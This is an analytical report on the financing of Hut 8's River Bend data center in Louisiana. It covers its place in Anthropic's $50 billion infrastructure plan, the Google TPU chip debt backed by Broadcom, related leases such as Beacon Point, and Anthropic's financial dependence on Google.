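Hut 8's costs are rising before the rent comes in. The River Bend bond's annual interest equals about two-thirds of that expected revenue, although the bond money covers it for now. Genoot also said that Hut 8 employs far more people than its signed leases require, because it is hiring for future projects. Hut 8 can afford this for a while. Hut 8 (2026) reported about $1.3 billion of cash and bitcoin at the end of March, but $489.0 million of that belonged to American Bitcoin, leaving $795.6 million for Hut 8.

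Analysts expect data center revenue to reach $239 million in 2027 and $1.2 billion in 2028, when it would make up more than 80% of Hut 8's total revenue. River Bend's projected $171 million is over two-thirds of the 2027 figure, so the forecast for that year depends heavily on the first halls opening on time.

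## How River Bend fits Anthropic's $50 billion plan

On 12 November 2025, five weeks before Hut 8 announced the River Bend lease, Anthropic said it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure and build data centers with Fluidstack in Texas and New York, "with more sites to come". River Bend, where Anthropic is the end user, looks like one of those sites, but Hut 8 did not mention the plan when it announced its partnership with Anthropic.

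### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic expected the sites to open throughout 2026 and to create about 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 construction jobs. It was building mainly to meet demand. It had more than 300,000 business customers, and the number of accounts worth over $100,000 a year had grown nearly sevenfold in a year. It also wanted more computing power for research, in buildings designed for its own workloads. Anthropic said it chose Fluidstack because the company could deliver "gigawatts of power" quickly, and it presented the plan as support for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

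The announcement doesn't give the megawatts at each site, a spending schedule or the split between buildings and chips. It also uses the word "investment" loosely. Anthropic promised "capital-efficient approaches", which in practice has meant that other companies borrow the money and Anthropic pays them over time. Anthropic itself spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, less than 1% of the $50 billion.

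### Whether River Bend counts toward the $50 billion

The timing and the partner suggest that River Bend is part of Anthropic's $50 billion plan. Anthropic had promised more sites with Fluidstack, and this one followed within weeks. Bradbury described River Bend as an expansion of Anthropic's work with Fluidstack, which could mean that it is part of the plan or in addition to it.

Anthropic probably counted only Texas and New York in the $50 billion plan. It did not name Louisiana, and River Bend will open in 2027, after the period Anthropic gave. Including River Bend would also mean that a site Anthropic had not yet named accounted for more than 40% of the plan's construction jobs, since Hut 8 expects about 1,000 workers there at the peak of construction.

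The late opening is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rest of the plan also appears to have been delayed. According to Sina Finance's source, all the sites with Google guarantees were still unfinished in July 2026.

The best evidence that Anthropic's plan includes River Bend is *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It traces the debt behind the plan to five data centers, including River Bend, that Fluidstack will lease for Anthropic's use. The last column below shows each project's debt divided by its IT capacity.

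| Project | Developer | IT capacity | Debt | Debt per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |

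These debts come to $15.2 billion. Another $34.5 billion for chips brings the total to $49.7 billion, almost exactly the size of Anthropic's $50 billion plan. The match may be partly luck. Epoch AI counted loans, which exclude the developers' own money, and Anthropic has not published a list of sites to check the selection against. Without River Bend, the total would be $46.4 billion, still fairly close to the plan.

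River Bend accounts for 17% of the capacity but 21% of the construction debt. Hut 8 borrowed far more per megawatt than TeraWulf or Cipher, partly because its own bond covers about 95% of the project's cost.

River Bend's link to Anthropic is also unusually well documented. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps a public list of Fluidstack's sites, marks that link as "Confirmed" and the one for Lake Mariner, in New York, as "Speculated". River Bend is therefore best understood as part of the same building program, whether or not Anthropic counts it toward the $50 billion.

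### Why the rent cannot be subtracted from $50 billion

River Bend's $7.0 billion is rent that Fluidstack will pay over 15 years, while the $50 billion seems to be mostly the upfront cost of buildings and chips. Subtracting the rent from the $50 billion therefore doesn't show how much is left to spend. Much of the rent will go toward repaying Hut 8's construction bond, so adding the rent to the construction cost would count the same building twice.

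A fairer comparison uses the cost of building and equipping the site. The building accounts for about $3.4 billion, including financing. The chips are harder to estimate because no one has published River Bend's share. If Anthropic spread the $34.5 billion of chips evenly over the five sites, River Bend would get about $5.9 billion of them. If it filled the building with chips at roughly $34.5 billion per gigawatt, they would cost about $8.5 billion.

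The whole project would then cost $9.3 billion to $11.9 billion, around a fifth of the $50 billion. That is close to the "up to $10 billion" that Louisiana officials gave for the first phase, which suggests that their figure includes the computers.

### The $35 billion chip deal

Apollo and Blackstone finalized the chip financing in early June 2026, according to Capacity's *Inside the $35bn deal* (2026). The financing pays for more than one gigawatt of Google's TPUs at sites that Fluidstack operates. Epoch AI says the five data centers will house these chips, so River Bend is very likely the Louisiana site in earlier reports of the deal.

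Anthropic could not easily have bought the chips itself because it had no credit rating and banks would not lend it that much, according to The Decoder. Google and Broadcom, which develops the TPUs with Google and resells them, did not want to keep the hardware on their own books. So a special-purpose company, AI XPV Platform, borrows from investors and leases the racks of chips to Anthropic for five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

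The debt has three parts, and Broadcom supports all but the last:

| Part | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6.0 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Broadcom would then cover what the A1 and A2 investors were still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The B investors would be repaid last, from whatever was left. They earn 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 investors for being repaid last and not having Broadcom's support, so the support alone is worth less than that.

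Anthropic has a more direct role in this arrangement than at River Bend because it owes the rent on the chips itself, with Broadcom as guarantor. At River Bend, Fluidstack's subsidiary owes the rent on the building, and Google is the guarantor. A failure at Anthropic could lead to claims on both guarantors.

The chip lease is also much shorter than the building lease, at five years against 15. Five years is sensible for chips, which go out of date quickly, but on the illustrative schedule used earlier, Fluidstack would still owe about $5.0 billion of rent on the building when the chip lease ends. By then the site will need new chips, or at least a new agreement for the old ones, and neither Anthropic nor Fluidstack has published a commitment to provide either.

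Anthropic's later orders are much larger than River Bend. The Decoder describes an April 2026 agreement under which Google will sell Broadcom another 3.5 gigawatts of TPU hardware for Anthropic, about 14 times River Bend's IT capacity.

### Anthropic becomes a tenant

In Kentucky, Anthropic is the tenant, as Fluidstack is at River Bend. Skibell reported that Anthropic's lease with TeraWulf is worth $19 billion over 20 years. That averages $950 million a year, about twice the River Bend average. Because Anthropic signed the lease, TeraWulf can claim the rent from it directly. Hut 8's public filings show no such claim on Anthropic under the River Bend lease.

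Anthropic may lease and manage more data centers itself. It has signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to do so in the US, totaling over one gigawatt of capacity, according to Rallies' *Anthropic Secures Over 1 GW in U.S. Data Center Leases*. Running its own sites would give Anthropic more control over costs, and it would not have to pay an operator's margin. But preliminary agreements can fall through, and Rallies is a weak source for a claim this large.

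Google could still provide a guarantee. Rallies reported that Anthropic was asking Google to back the rent on these sites, and The Energy Mag's *Nexus Seeks $15B for Anthropic Texas AI Data Center With Google Backstop* describes a similar plan for a project by the developer Nexus. At such sites, Google would guarantee Anthropic's own payments, with no operator in between.

### Beacon Point

Hut 8 described the tenant of its other large campus, Beacon Point in Texas, as a "high-investment-grade company", according to Bloomberg Law. That seems to rule out Anthropic as the direct tenant, since Anthropic had no credit rating. A tenant with strong credit also has less need for a guarantor like Google.

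The same tenant signed a second lease in July 2026, according to CFi.CN's *Hut 8签98亿AI数据中心15年大单 股价早盘涨5%* (2026). Each lease is worth $9.8 billion over 15 years. Together they cover 704 MW of IT capacity and fill the campus. Hut 8 had redesigned the first data hall around Nvidia's chips, which let it fit 57% more computing on the same land and power.

Anthropic may still end up using Beacon Point. A reported $35 billion contract there involves Lambda, a cloud operator that The Information describes as closely tied to Nvidia, its largest supplier. If the report is right, Lambda would probably run the computers rather than hold Hut 8's lease, because few such operators have a high credit rating. Anthropic would then use Nvidia chips in one Hut 8 building and, most likely, Google chips in another.

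### Has anyone taken up the optional capacity?

There is no sign that Fluidstack has expanded at River Bend. Hut 8's contracted total in July 2026 was 949 MW of IT capacity, the sum of River Bend's first 245 MW and Beacon Point's 704 MW. *Fluidstack Announces $7 Billion Data Center Lease With Hut 8* (2025), by Fluidstack's law firm, Cooley, confirms that Fluidstack holds the right of first offer at River Bend.

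The grid figures also support this. Hut 8 had 1,330 MW of utility capacity under contract in early November, according to EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026). That equals River Bend's original 330 MW plus 1,000 MW at Beacon Point.

The separate option for Hut 8 and Anthropic to develop up to 1,050 MW elsewhere may have become harder to use. When Hut 8 announced the option, it had 1,230 MW under development at three sites in Texas and Illinois. Beacon Point almost certainly made up 1,000 MW of that, and it is now leased to another tenant. That would leave about 230 MW, so Anthropic would need sites that Hut 8 has added since or has yet to find.

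### The lease of 1 December 2026

Hut 8's newest lease raised the company's total contracted utility capacity to 1,530 MW. The lease covers about 200 MW for 18 years, and Hut 8 has not disclosed the location or named the "developer of frontier AI models" that signed it. If the tenant is Anthropic, the lease might count as part of the optional capacity at other sites.

The new project is unlikely to be an expansion of River Bend, because an expansion would need new power and this project uses power that is already connected. Hut 8 appears to be taking that power from bitcoin mining. On the same day, Hut 8 told American Bitcoin to remove about 200 MW of mining machines, according to an automated summary of the filing, secwatch.observer's *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026). American Bitcoin could receive up to $460 million for giving up its space, according to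 CP24's *American Bitcoin shares jump on US$460 million Hut 8 mining-site deal* (2026).

The tenant is paying a high price for that power. If the whole $7.2 billion is base rent rising by 3% a year, the first year's rent is about $308 million, or $1.54 million per megawatt of utility capacity. The equivalent figure at River Bend is $1.14 million, about a quarter less. A connected site can open sooner, and Hut 8 aims to finish this one in the second quarter of 2027, when the first hall at River Bend is also due. A longer lease and a different building could explain part of the difference in rent. A right of first offer does not normally fix a price, so Fluidstack may have to pay more for any expansion at River Bend than it pays for the first phase.

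Hut 8 put the total value of its contracts at $35.4 billion, but EconoTimes noticed that its earlier contracts, worth $26.6 billion, and the new lease add up to $33.8 billion, which is $1.6 billion less. With all renewal options included, Hut 8's total of $89.1 billion almost exactly matches the sum of the separate leases. One possible explanation is that a tenant turned some optional years into committed ones. A sixteenth year at Beacon Point would be worth about $1.6 billion at 3% annual increases, but Hut 8 has not confirmed this. An expansion at River Bend would not explain the gap well because it would also have raised the capacity total.

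### Anthropic's dependence on Google

Google invests in Anthropic, supplies it with chips and guarantees data center leases for it, while Google's Gemini models compete with Claude. The *Financial Times*, as summarized by The Decoder, estimated that $200 billion of contracts depend on Anthropic continuing to make its lease payments. Anthropic and OpenAI are counting on their revenue growing 20 to 30 times by 2029, and these arrangements could collapse if growth is slower.

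Epoch AI is more optimistic. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, up from about $9 billion when the year began, so the company is much larger than when it announced the plan and has more revenue to make the payments. Investors also lent $4.5 billion for the chips without Broadcom's support, which suggests they were willing to rely on Anthropic and the resale value of the racks. This is good evidence that Anthropic can raise money now, but weaker evidence about River Bend, where the rent runs until 2042 and lenders relied on Google's credit.

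Anthropic could lose River Bend's capacity to Google, a competitor. If Anthropic got into trouble and Fluidstack stopped paying, Google could take over the site and use it for its own services. Google can also influence how fast Anthropic grows by choosing which new sites to guarantee, although there is no public evidence that it has used this power against Anthropic.

Anthropic wants several gigawatts of TPUs, and Google would find it hard to replace such a customer. Google talked to the cloud operators CoreWeave and Crusoe about hosting TPUs, but those talks led to little, according to The Information. It then worked with Fluidstack to deliver the chips to Anthropic.

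Google accounts for about 44% of Anthropic's commitments to three cloud companies, according to figures Sean took from the IPO filing. Leasing its own buildings would make Anthropic less dependent on Fluidstack, but it would still depend on Google wherever landlords and lenders insisted on a Google guarantee.
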